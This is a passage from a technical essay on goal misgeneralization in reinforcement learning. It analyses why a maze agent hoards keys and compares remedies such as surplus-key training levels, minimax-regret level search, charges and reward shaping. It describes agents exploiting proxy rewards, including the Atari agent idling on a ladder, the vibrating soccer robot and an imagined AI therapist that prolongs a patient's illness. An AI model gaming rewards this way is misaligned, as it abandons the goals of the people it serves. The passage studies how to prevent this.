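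These results explain why a means can be worth rewarding, and Langosco and colleagues cite the 2010 paper for this reason. They don't directly explain the key collector. In both experiments, a search over thousands of reward functions picked out the ones that worked and built them into the agent from the start, whereas nobody built in a reward for keys. Applying this argument to the key collector would require showing that an agent that treats keys as an end opens more chests in training than an equally limited agent that aims at chests, and no published result compares the two. The thirst experiment does resemble the test, because in each case a pull towards the means that suits one balance of resources is too strong for another.

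### When the reward function pays for the means

Rewarding a means can also go badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that in one small example even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible outcome. They study a designer whose reward function mixes up reward and value. Let $r$ be the true reward of each state and $V_*$ its value, here the reward above average that an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, for some $c>0$ and some constant $k$,

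$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The number $\beta$, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policy is best.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives 0 and can try to move to the instrumental goal. Each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$, so the wait is usually long. At the instrumental goal, the agent receives −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ and returns to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and averages a reward of $\varepsilon(M-1)/(1+2\varepsilon)$ per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging −1 per step.

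Take $M = 1000$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a degree of conflation of only 0.1. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the definition gives these proxy rewards:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 942 | 93 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 972 | 997 |

The terminal goal still has a much higher proxy reward than the instrumental one. But an agent that keeps cycling collects only about 31 proxy reward per step, because it spends most of its time waiting, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 93. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets a true reward of −1 per step instead of 28.

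The theorem shows that this happens for any fixed minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however small, once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The proof uses $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. Marklund and colleagues take two conditions from the example that should make other environments equally sensitive: some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have high value and the agent can visit them often, although their reward is well below average.

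A reward function that treats a means as an end can also arise without anyone intending it. Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behavior. The standard method assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, but people also consider how promising the situation is at the end. If they compare single steps from the same state in this way, with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant. The degree of conflation is then 1, and with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the disaster occurs when $M$ is above about 1.03.

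Marklund and colleagues take a real example from agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key that it needs to complete the level, which ends the game. The learned reward function gave reward for reaching the top rung, presumably because an agent there is about to get the key, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns proxy reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end that reward, so the therapist might keep assigning one-minute exercises and never longer ones.

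The theorem is about faulty reward functions, so it doesn't apply to the key collector, because the reward in keys and chests is correct. The agent's critic does assign a high value to holding a key, but a critic is meant to value states that lead to reward. If the agent received 0.99 as a *reward* for holding a key, it would get it again on every step and could stand still for ever. In PPO, however, the actor learns from changes in the critic's estimate. An agent that stands still with a key has an error of $0.999 \times 0.99 - 0.99 \approx -0.001$ on every step, so training slightly discourages waiting. Picking up a key produces a positive learning signal once, and after that only progress towards a chest can produce another.

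Marklund and colleagues limit the theorem to their three states and expect that real reward functions will rarely fit their definition exactly. The two conditions still help show what would happen if a designer did reward keys. Chests satisfy the condition on high rewards, since each opens only once. Whether the other condition holds depends on how the designer rewards keys. If the agent received a reward for every step it held a key, it could collect reward without limit and might never open a chest. Rewards for picking up keys would be limited by the number of keys available.

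The trained agent mostly behaves as if it had the second kind of reward, so its hoarding usually ends. The exception is the agent that spent the rest of its episode at the inventory icons. Its behavior looks much like that of the agent on the ladder, but it was never rewarded for being there.

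## Changing the training levels

The reward in keys and chests is already correct, so a designer who wants to stop the hoarding might start by changing the levels. If the agent hoards because during training it almost never had a key it couldn't use, adding levels with surplus keys should help, because an agent loses reward in them by fetching every key. Moving the keys and chests around should not help, because a key opens a chest wherever the two are. Adding more levels with scarce keys should not help either, because fetching the next key is a good idea in all of them.

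The two negative predictions hold up fairly well. Both published versions of the game already place the keys and chests at random, and agents hoard keys in both. As for the number of levels, Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew new levels for every round of training. They ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps per round and trained for 400 million steps. If each maze got its own level, an agent trained on about 3 million levels, and it still collected too many keys when the training mix included no levels with surplus keys. However, the two groups used different programs, and neither varied the number of levels alone.

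### Levels that tell the goals apart

Testing the positive prediction requires a way to say which levels count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a level by what happens to an agent that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, and $\tilde V(\pi;\theta)$ its return under the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if

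$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde V(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best intended return by more than $C$.

In the corridor with one chest and one surplus key, the agent that got equal reward for both objects lost about 0.008 by fetching the key first, so that level is distinguishing for $C = 0.005$ but not for $C = 0.01$.

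The definition is deliberately one-sided. It concerns whether training penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal, not whether a perfect chest opener would score badly on that goal. Even in a distinguishing level, the agent may avoid the penalty, because several policies may be equally good for the proxy and the agent may happen to follow one that isn't penalized.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify keys-and-chests levels by counting the keys and chests, although an exact classification would depend on every wall and object. A level with 10 keys and 3 chests counts as distinguishing, but one with 3 keys and 10 chests does not. This method mislabels some levels with surplus keys as distinguishing, because all their keys lie on the way to the chests or walls cut off most of the keys. These levels do no harm in training, but they make the true share of distinguishing levels slightly smaller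 than the stated share.

### How many levels need surplus keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each training level surplus keys with probability $\alpha$ and scarce keys otherwise. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and also included 0% and 100%. The mazes stayed at 13 × 13 squares, and the agents learned by PPO with a network much like the original one. Drawing levels from a fixed mix, known as domain randomization, is the standard method for training in varied environments.

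For the test, each agent played 256 surplus-key levels for 512 steps each. Since an episode lasts at most 128 steps, the agent had at least four attempts at each level. The researchers ran the same experiment in two simpler mazes, where a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In one maze, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. In the other, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.

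In keys and chests, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized unless about 10% or more of the levels had surplus keys. The threshold was similar in the corner task and about 1% in the dish task. Levels with surplus keys therefore help, as the diagnosis predicts, but not when there are only a few among thousands of ordinary levels.

A low return could also mean that an agent plays badly or that the levels offer little reward. Some test levels contain chests that no agent can reach, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the return of agents trained entirely on surplus-key levels as the highest to expect. They could have plotted regret instead, since their program computes the best possible return for every level. To rule out bad play, they also tested all the agents on scarce-key levels, and nearly all did well. On the surplus-key levels, agents with lower returns carried more keys.

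This last measurement is consistent with hoarding but doesn't prove it. An agent that is bad at finding chests also carries its keys for longer, and it walks over more keys while it wanders.

Only the agents trained solely on surplus-key levels did poorly on scarce-key levels. This is roughly the original experiment in reverse, with keys suddenly scarce instead of chests. So a designer can't fix the hoarding by replacing one kind of level with the other. The agent needs to train on both, so that it has to look at the numbers of keys and chests to do well.

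### Earlier attempts in other games

Langosco and colleagues had already tried a similar remedy in CoinRun, where they placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. They counted dying or getting stuck in ordinary levels as a capability failure, and reaching the end of a test level without touching the coin as goal misgeneralization. Agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, and higher percentages helped further. They tried nothing between 0% and 2%, so a smaller share might also be enough.

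*Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far the coin could move rather than how often it moved. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. The agent trained in the maze with cheese in the corner needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

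A comparable test for keys and chests would check whether a mild surplus of keys in training is enough to prevent the proxy goal. An agent could train on some levels with 5 keys and 4 chests, then be tested with 10 keys and 3 chests. Neither published version of the game includes such a test. The training signal against collecting extra keys would probably be weak, because one surplus key takes the agent only a few steps to collect.

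In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes alone stopped agents from collecting useless shields, although every level still started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random. Comparison with a random agent is a useful way to judge whether an agent has stopped pursuing something, and it would work for surplus keys as well.

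All these agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had leveled off. More training on short episodes would therefore probably have done little to correct the shield-collecting agent, which needed experience of situations without monsters.

Longer episodes should not stop the agent from learning to collect keys as a goal, however, because levels with scarce keys still have unopened chests when the keys run out. For this game, the designer has to change the numbers of keys and chests.

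### Why a small loss needs many levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, then at least one policy meets this standard while pursuing the proxy goal in every level.

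The proof constructs that policy. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1, the whole return, in distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a share $\beta$ of the levels is $C$-distinguishing after training, the same policy loses more than $\beta C$ on average. The theorem shows only that training *can* end with such a policy.

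The proof allows for the worst case, in which pursuing the proxy costs everything. A key collector loses much less. If it loses only $L$ in each distinguishing level, its average loss in training is $\alpha L$, and the tolerance excludes it only when

$$\alpha > \frac{\varepsilon}{L}.$$

These examples assume a tolerance of 1% of the best return. In the dish task, an agent that heads for an empty dish loses the whole reward, because reaching the dish ends the episode. $L$ is then 1, so a share above 1% is enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, a key collector that opens all three chests, each 40 steps late, would lose $1 - 0.999^{40}$, or about 3.9% of its return, so more than 25% of the levels would need surplus keys. If it also runs out of time and leaves one of the three chests closed in a quarter of the levels, its loss rises to about 12%, and the necessary share falls to about 8%.

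This agrees well with the measured thresholds of about 1% for the dish and 10% for the keys, but not with the result for the corner task. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there when the cheese is elsewhere usually loses the whole reward, as in the dish task. Yet the corner task also needed about 10%, so the size of the loss can't be the only thing that matters.

Robustness also depends on how easily the network picks up the proxy. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent six identical grids showing where the dish was and one showing the cheese, to bias it towards the dish. When they showed the dish in a single grid, agents trained on a fixed mix were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The loss from going to an empty dish was the same in both cases.

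Comparisons between the games are also loose because the keys-and-chests agents trained for twice as many steps as the others and got a bonus for varied moves that was ten times as large. The larger bonus could outweigh a small penalty for detours. The calculation is therefore better suited to explaining why a tiny share isn't enough than to predicting the exact threshold.

Longer training should lower the tolerance, since the agent has more time to correct small faults. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish task by extending training on the fixed mix from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the mix, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. The smaller the share, the less the extra training helped. They did not repeat this with keys and chests, where the smaller loss per level should make correction slower.

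### Training against the largest regret

A fixed mix lets an agent make up for large losses in rare levels by doing well in common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't allow this, called minimax expected regret. For each policy, it considers the distribution of levels on which that policy's regret is largest, and it prefers the policy for which this worst case is smallest:

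$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a distribution over levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from it. If an agent hoards keys, its regret is largest in levels where hoarding reduces its reward. Those levels then determine how the policy is evaluated, however rarely the original generator produces them.

The second theorem shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on *any* distribution over the same levels. If a policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one it meets after training. Conversely, a policy that stays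 within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5% and surplus keys appear in 1% of the levels. Under the fixed mix, a policy could lose up to half its return in every surplus-key level and stay within the tolerance, while under minimax regret it could lose at most 0.5% in any level.

However, the guarantee applies to reward, not directly to keys. An agent that always makes the short detour in the corridor with one chest loses about 0.8%, so it passes if the tolerance is 1%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has stopped pursuing surplus keys.

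The guarantee also becomes weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. For example, an agent with a narrow view might reach a fork where a chest is at the end of one of two corridors, each 25 steps long. If it picks the wrong corridor, it opens the chest 50 steps late. An agent that chooses at random loses about 2.4% of the return on average, and no policy can do better on both versions of the level. If hoarding loses less than that, the fork remains the worst case, and the agent can keep hoarding without doing worse on the objective.

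In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain that once the agent has reached the lowest possible bound on its regret, the program that selects levels keeps presenting ones in which it cannot improve. They propose a refined objective to deal with this. The agent in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of keys and chests largely avoids the problem because it sees the whole grid, but an agent with the narrow view that one of Barnett's readers had in mind would face it.

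Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels with the lowest return, which doesn't require working out the best possible return, but this failed badly. In the corner task, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels selected for training, compared with about 18% of levels straight from the generator. No agent can earn anything in those levels, so it has nothing to learn from them. Selecting levels by regret avoids them, because their regret is zero. The lowest-return method also failed in keys and chests, where the agents did poorly even on scarce-key levels.

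### How the level search works

No program can check every possible maze for the one with the largest regret. The practical methods keep a collection of promising levels, called a buffer, and improve it during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a buffer of 4,096 levels. The simpler of their two methods, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, the program draws new levels from the original mix and runs the current agent on them without training it. It estimates the regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
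2. In a replay round, the program picks levels from the buffer, favoring those with high estimated regret. The agent trains on them, and the program updates the estimates.

The method runs an average of two search rounds for each replay round. It can raise the share of surplus-key levels in training only by replaying levels the generator has already produced.

The more advanced method, ACCEL, adds a round of editing after each replay round. The program makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just played. Each change may add or remove a wall, or move the agent's starting point, a key or a chest. The program then estimates the agent's regret in the edited level and may add that level to the buffer. In the main experiments, the edits never changed the numbers of keys and chests. They therefore couldn't turn a level with scarce keys into one with surplus keys, but they could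 produce many similar levels from a single surplus-key level.

If each of the 256 parallel mazes gets its own level, ACCEL draws about 3 million new levels in a full training run. At the smallest positive share, 0.001%, only about 30 of them have surplus keys, and the first appears, on average, after nearly 400 search rounds. An agent trained on a fixed mix plays each such level only once. ACCEL keeps the level in its buffer as long as the agent's regret on it is high, and edited copies of the level can fill more and more of the remaining places.

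The search takes extra computing time. A keys-and-chests run lasted about 110 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 60 for the fixed mix. The agent trained for the same number of steps in both, so the extra time went into finding levels.

### An exact estimate of regret

Calculating the regret requires the best possible return in each level. In keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues find this return with the program that compares 21,600 plans. The program first finds the shortest path between every pair of objects, then adds up the steps in each plan. An agent following a plan may cross a key or chest earlier than planned, but this can only raise the return, so the best plan still gives the right maximum.

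With this exact figure, ACCEL was robust at every positive share tested in all three games. In keys and chests, the fixed mix needed about 10%, while ACCEL was robust at 0.001%. This is the strongest evidence for the diagnosis, because the ACCEL agents had the same reward and learning algorithm as the hoarders. The search mainly changed which levels they trained on, favoring those with surplus keys.

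Replay without edits was less robust when surplus-key levels were very rare. When their share was zero, neither method could help, because no surplus-key level ever entered the buffer and the edits could not create one.

To see how much the edits contributed, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ACCEL with three variants. In one, the last edit reset the numbers of keys and chests, so edited levels had surplus keys only as often as levels in the original mix. When that mix contained few surplus-key levels, the reset turned most copies of a useful level back into ordinary ones, and the agents did worse. A second variant reset the numbers in only about 65% of the edited levels, and its results fell between those of ACCEL and the first variant. ACCEL's advantage therefore seems to come largely from copying the rare levels once it has found them.

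In the third variant, the program flipped a coin for each edited level to decide whether keys or chests were scarce. Half of all edited levels had surplus keys by design, so this variant filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the original mix contained none. The designer had in effect changed the generator, but in a different part of the program.

### An estimate from the agent's own attempts

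Few real tasks come with a program that calculates the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate that needs no knowledge of the game. It takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts the average return of the current policy:

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

This worked reasonably well in the two cheese mazes. In keys and chests, the search no longer favored surplus-key levels, and ACCEL did worse than training on a fixed mix of levels.

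The estimate depends on luck. It shows a large regret only if the agent has at some point done much better in that level than it usually does. With ten chests around, an agent that plays carelessly will sometimes run into three of them quickly, so its best attempt comes close to the true maximum. With three chests in the whole maze, it rarely gets a high return by chance. A hoarder collects keys first in nearly every attempt, and its best attempt is hardly better than its average one. Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the order of two levels:

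| | Scarce keys | Surplus keys |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Agent's best return so far | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| Agent's average return now | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| True regret | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Estimated regret | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The surplus-key level has more than twice the true regret of the scarce-key level but only a quarter of the estimated regret, so the program prioritizes keeping the scarce-key level.

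The published settings suggest a further problem for new levels. A search round lasts 128 steps, which is also the maximum episode length. If the agent uses all 128 steps on its first attempt, the round produces only one return, so the best return equals the average and the estimated regret is exactly zero. An agent that hoards until time runs out would therefore make the level look as though it left no room for improvement.

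The mistake can also sustain itself. The agent trains only on levels from the buffer, so if a surplus-key level drops out, the agent can't practice on it and never achieves the high return that would have revealed its regret. With a fixed mix that includes 10% surplus-key levels, the agent keeps training on them whatever their estimated regret. This may be why the simpler method did better.

The edits seem to make matters worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that biased estimates misled ACCEL even more than they misled replay without edits. A plausible reason is that ACCEL copies levels with high estimates, which here were scarce-key levels, and the copies took up space in the buffer.

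They suggest training a second agent to find out what return is possible, or using the critic's predictions. The critic's own errors might make it useful. If it has learned to count keys and ignore chests, it will predict far too much reward in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests. The gap between its prediction and the actual return would then be large, so the program would select the levels the agent needs. But the critic would also predict too much reward in a level with 10 reachable keys and no reachable chest, where the agent can't earn anything.

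### What the remedy takes for granted

The designer doesn't have to know that the agent pursues keys, because the search looks for any level in which the agent does much worse than it could. This is an advantage over adding surplus-key levels by hand, which requires someone to have thought of the problem. The designer still needs a generator that can produce surplus keys, or edits that can introduce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that one can train in distinguishing levels once one has found them. In their maze, producing surplus keys only means changing two numbers. If a designer's simulator always produced more chests than keys, even a perfect search would find no level in which a key collector did much worse than it could.

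The remedy also relies on a correct reward in the unusual levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Suppose a programming error also gave the agent a reward of 1 for each key, but only in levels with surplus keys. If the mix of levels were fixed and included very few of these, the error would hardly affect training. But the error would raise the best possible return in these levels from 3 to 13, so a search based on regret would fill the buffer with them and train the agent to collect all ten keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for ways to encourage safe behavior there anyway.

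## Changing the reward, the agent or its deployment

Changing the training levels works only if the designer can produce levels in which hoarding loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, designers may have to start from different assumptions, and they point to work on agents that ask an expert for help. A designer could also change the reward, let the agent plan with a model of the rules, look for predictions that hold across environments, or state the goal in words. No published experiment with either version of the game includes any of these remedies. The arguments about keys below are therefore untested inferences from the rules, and all the measurements come from other games.

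### Charging for keys

Suppose the agent receives a small penalty $c$ for each key it picks up, while opening a chest still gives a reward of 1. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, picking up a key and using it gives a net reward of $1-c$. This is positive for any penalty below 1, so the best policy still collects every key. An agent that would collect keys without limit receives the same penalties there as one that would stop when the chests run out, because the chests never run out. If the penalty is above 1, the best policy is to leave keys and chests alone, so no penalty teaches the agent when to stop.

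The charge hardly weakens the learning signal either. In the earlier example, a half-trained agent managed to fetch and use the last loose key 60% of the time, and the critic's error at the pickup was about 0.39. With a charge of 0.1, the value before the pickup falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the error becomes

$$-0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.99 - 0.54 \approx 0.35.$$

A charge for each key collected becomes useful once training includes some levels with surplus keys. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and a hoarder collects every key and opens all three chests 40 steps late. Without a charge, it loses about 3.9% of its return. With a charge of 0.1 per key, the seven surplus keys raise the loss to about 30% (ignoring the discount on the charges). If training excludes only agents that lose more than 1% of their return on average, surplus-key levels must make up over 25% of training to exclude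 this hoarder without the charge, and just over 3% with it.

But the charge also changes the task. The agent picks up keys automatically, so it now has a reason to avoid stepping on them. With three chests still to open and a charge of 0.1, it would gain by walking up to 33 extra steps to avoid a single surplus key. A smaller charge would reduce this problem, but also the penalty for hoarding.

Penalizing the agent only for keys left over at the end of an episode would target hoarding more precisely, but the penalty would almost never apply during training. When keys are scarce, the agent has none left over unless it runs out of time.

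### A bonus that the agent pays back

Designers often reward partial progress to speed up learning, but this can go wrong. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) mention a simulated soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. They asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy.

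Their answer is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is. On a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The bonus depends on the change in potential, so the agent gains when it enters a promising state and pays when it leaves.

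Suppose the potential is 0.5 for each key in the inventory, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999, and a bonus on step $s$ is weighted by $\gamma^{s-1}$. An agent with no keys walks 4 steps to a key, then 9 steps to a chest. It receives the following.

| Steps | What happens | Bonus on each step | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Walks to the key | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Picks up the key | 0.4995 | 0.4980 |
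| 5–12 | Carries the key | −0.0005 | −0.0040 |
| 13 | Opens the chest, which uses up the key | −0.5 | −0.4940 |

The contributions add up to zero. The agent still earns 1 for the chest, but by then it has paid back everything it received for the key. The same cancellation occurs on any route. If an episode has $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials drop out, and the bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

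If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy in a level by the same amount, so the optimal policies don't change.

This is also why shaping can't stop the hoarding. If two policies earn the same return in the training levels, they still do after shaping, and small differences in return also stay the same. The 8-step detour in the corridor lowers the agent's return by 0.008 with or without the bonus, so shaping, unlike a charge, doesn't make a rare surplus-key level count for more.

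A designer might try to write the right rule into the potential by counting only keys for which a closed chest is left:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.5 \times \min(\text{keys held},\ \text{closed chests}).$$

An agent that picked up a surplus key would then get no bonus for it. But in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, this potential always equals 0.5 times the number of keys held. The agent therefore receives the same rewards as before and can't learn the designer's condition from them.

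Amin and Singh, cited by Langosco and colleagues, distinguish two reasons why an observer can't always work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. Some reward functions lead to the same behavior in every situation, for example when one is twice the other. Others lead to the same behavior only in the situations the observer has seen. Shaping replaces a reward function with one that is equivalent in every situation. "Open chests" and "collect keys" match only in the situations the observer has seen, so only a situation where they lead to different behavior can help.

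Shaping can still affect which of two tied policies training finds. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple learners that store a separate value for each state and action, shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. A bonus for picking up a key rewards the agent for fetching keys before its critic has learned anything about chests. If the agent became a key collector because the strongest learning signal came at keys, the bonus could strengthen that habit.

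Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping can change the best policy if the potential of the final state isn't zero. When that potential is zero, an agent that ends an episode with unspent keys loses the bonus for all of them on the last step. If the programmer forgets to set it to zero, the agent keeps the bonus. In the corridor with seven surplus keys, the hoarder that opened the chest on step 61 would finish with seven keys and keep a bonus of about 3.3, more than three times the reward for opening the chest.

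The mistake would be easy to miss when keys are scarce in training, because a competent agent has used all its keys by the end. It would matter once the designer added levels with surplus keys, where it would reward the hoarding those levels were meant to discourage.

Marklund and colleagues argue that treating a means as an end is not harmless shaping. In their three-state example, the faulty reward function rewards the agent on every step it stays at the instrumental goal, whereas a potential-based bonus without discounting would reward it only when it arrives.

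A designer can also use a language model for part of the work. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) have a language model analyze an agent's policies during training and identify scenarios in which the agent might fail. They then run the agent in those scenarios and learn a reward model from the language model's preferences. For keys and chests, identifying scenarios looks more useful than learning a reward. A language model told that the agent collects keys in mazes full of chests might well suggest a maze with few chests, though the designer would still need a way to build it. The original reward is already correct, so a learned one could only add errors. For example, if the language model preferred clips in which the agent picks up a key, the learned reward would favor picking up keys, which the game never rewarded.

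### Planning with the rules

A planner chooses its moves by working out where different sequences of moves would lead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a planner that knows the walls, objects and rules to find the best possible return. An agent that followed its best plan would fetch three of the ten keys and leave the other seven unless they lay on its way. It wouldn't need training with surplus keys to do this, because it would calculate a key's value from the chests present rather than from what keys were worth in the past.

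Planning changes how the agent uses the reward path without changing the path itself, so it is the only remedy here that clearly works without surplus keys in training. But it requires an accurate model and the right reward. A planner that maximizes a learned reward for keys would hoard them more efficiently than the trained agent, because it could find the shortest route through all of them.

Many planners also look only a few steps ahead and use a learned value estimate beyond that. Suppose the corridor agent plans 4 steps ahead and holds one key, with a loose key 4 steps to the left and the only chest 5 steps to the right. Going right leaves it next to the chest with one key, and going left leaves it with two keys. If its value estimate counts keys and ignores chests, it values going right at about 1 and going left at about 2, so it goes left even though its model predicted every step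 correctly. A longer search that reached the chest whether the agent first went left or right would correct the mistake, provided the model also predicted that no chest would remain afterwards.

If the agent also has to learn the model, much depends on what the model predicts. The rule that a chest and a key disappear when they meet is local, and it occurs about three times per episode in training. A model that learned this rule could apply it to a maze with three chests. A model that learned to summarize the whole maze might predict that another chest will turn up somewhere, because one always did in training.

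A planning agent could check its own targets before pursuing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and then use an estimator to judge whether they can reach them. The work was not designed around goal misgeneralization, but it argues that such an estimator reduces the problem by rejecting bad targets. For the key collector, a good estimator should reject the inventory icons, which are impossible to pick up, and so free the agent from the corner. But a surplus key is reachable, so checking reachability alone gives no grounds to reject it. The agent also needs to know whether reaching the key is useful.

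### What robustness implies about the agent's model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to that environment. The lower its regret, the more accurate the model has to be. They prove this by reconstructing the model from the agent's choices under different changes, which give information about cause and effect.

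The theorem assumes that the agent is already robust. An agent that does well only on levels with scarce keys doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has learned how keys and chests depend on each other. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train a robust agent.

The theorem also covers only decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis for a patient, that affect the payoff directly and not by changing the surroundings. Picking up a key helps only by changing what the agent can do next. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with sequences of actions. It shows that if an agent can reliably achieve many different goals that take several steps, its policy contains enough information to recover a model of what its actions do. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true in the maze because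 an opened chest never closes again within an episode.

Even so, the second result suggests that a designer could try training the agent on more goals. The key collector trained for only one goal, and a crude sense of what keys are worth was enough to pursue it. Goals such as "end with exactly two keys" or "open one chest and stop" would require a more detailed understanding of the same rules, and an agent could practice these goals in mazes with scarce keys.

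### Predictions that hold across environments

Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". An invariant predictor uses only relationships that stay the same across several training environments. In CoinRun, for example, the coin could be at the end of the level in one environment and in the middle in another. Touching the coin would predict reward in both environments, but reaching the end would predict it only in the first, so an invariant predictor would use the coin.

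Keys don't fit this description as well, because a key is a cause of the reward. A method that discarded every feature whose relationship with reward varied would discard the number of keys, and an agent that ignores keys can't open chests. The scarcer object always limits the reward, so the method has to find a rule that combines the number of keys and the number of chests.

The environments therefore need different ratios of keys to chests, but different ratios aren't always enough. Suppose one environment has 3 keys and 10 chests and another has 5 keys and 10 chests. The number of keys predicts the reward perfectly in both, so the proxy passes the test of invariance. Like ordinary training, the method needs at least one environment with more keys than chests.

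What it might do is make a few of them go further. Krueger and colleagues (2021) propose an objective, risk extrapolation, that adds up the prediction error $R_e$ in each environment $e$ and penalizes differences between environments:

$$\sum_e R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ignoring discounting, suppose a critic predicts one opened chest per key. At the start of a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it correctly predicts a return of 3. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it predicts 10 instead of 3, a squared error of 49. If only 1% of the levels have surplus keys, the average squared error is 0.49. Risk extrapolation instead uses the variance of the two errors, 0 and 49, which is about 600 however few levels have surplus keys.

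The program needs each level labeled by environment, so somebody has to sort the levels by ratio or by something related to it. The penalty in this example also acts only on the critic, so the actor might keep making short detours, which still reduce its reward very little.

### Asking an expert

The remedies so far are meant to give the agent the right behavior before deployment. Another approach is to let the agent ask for help in new situations, where it may behave badly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*.

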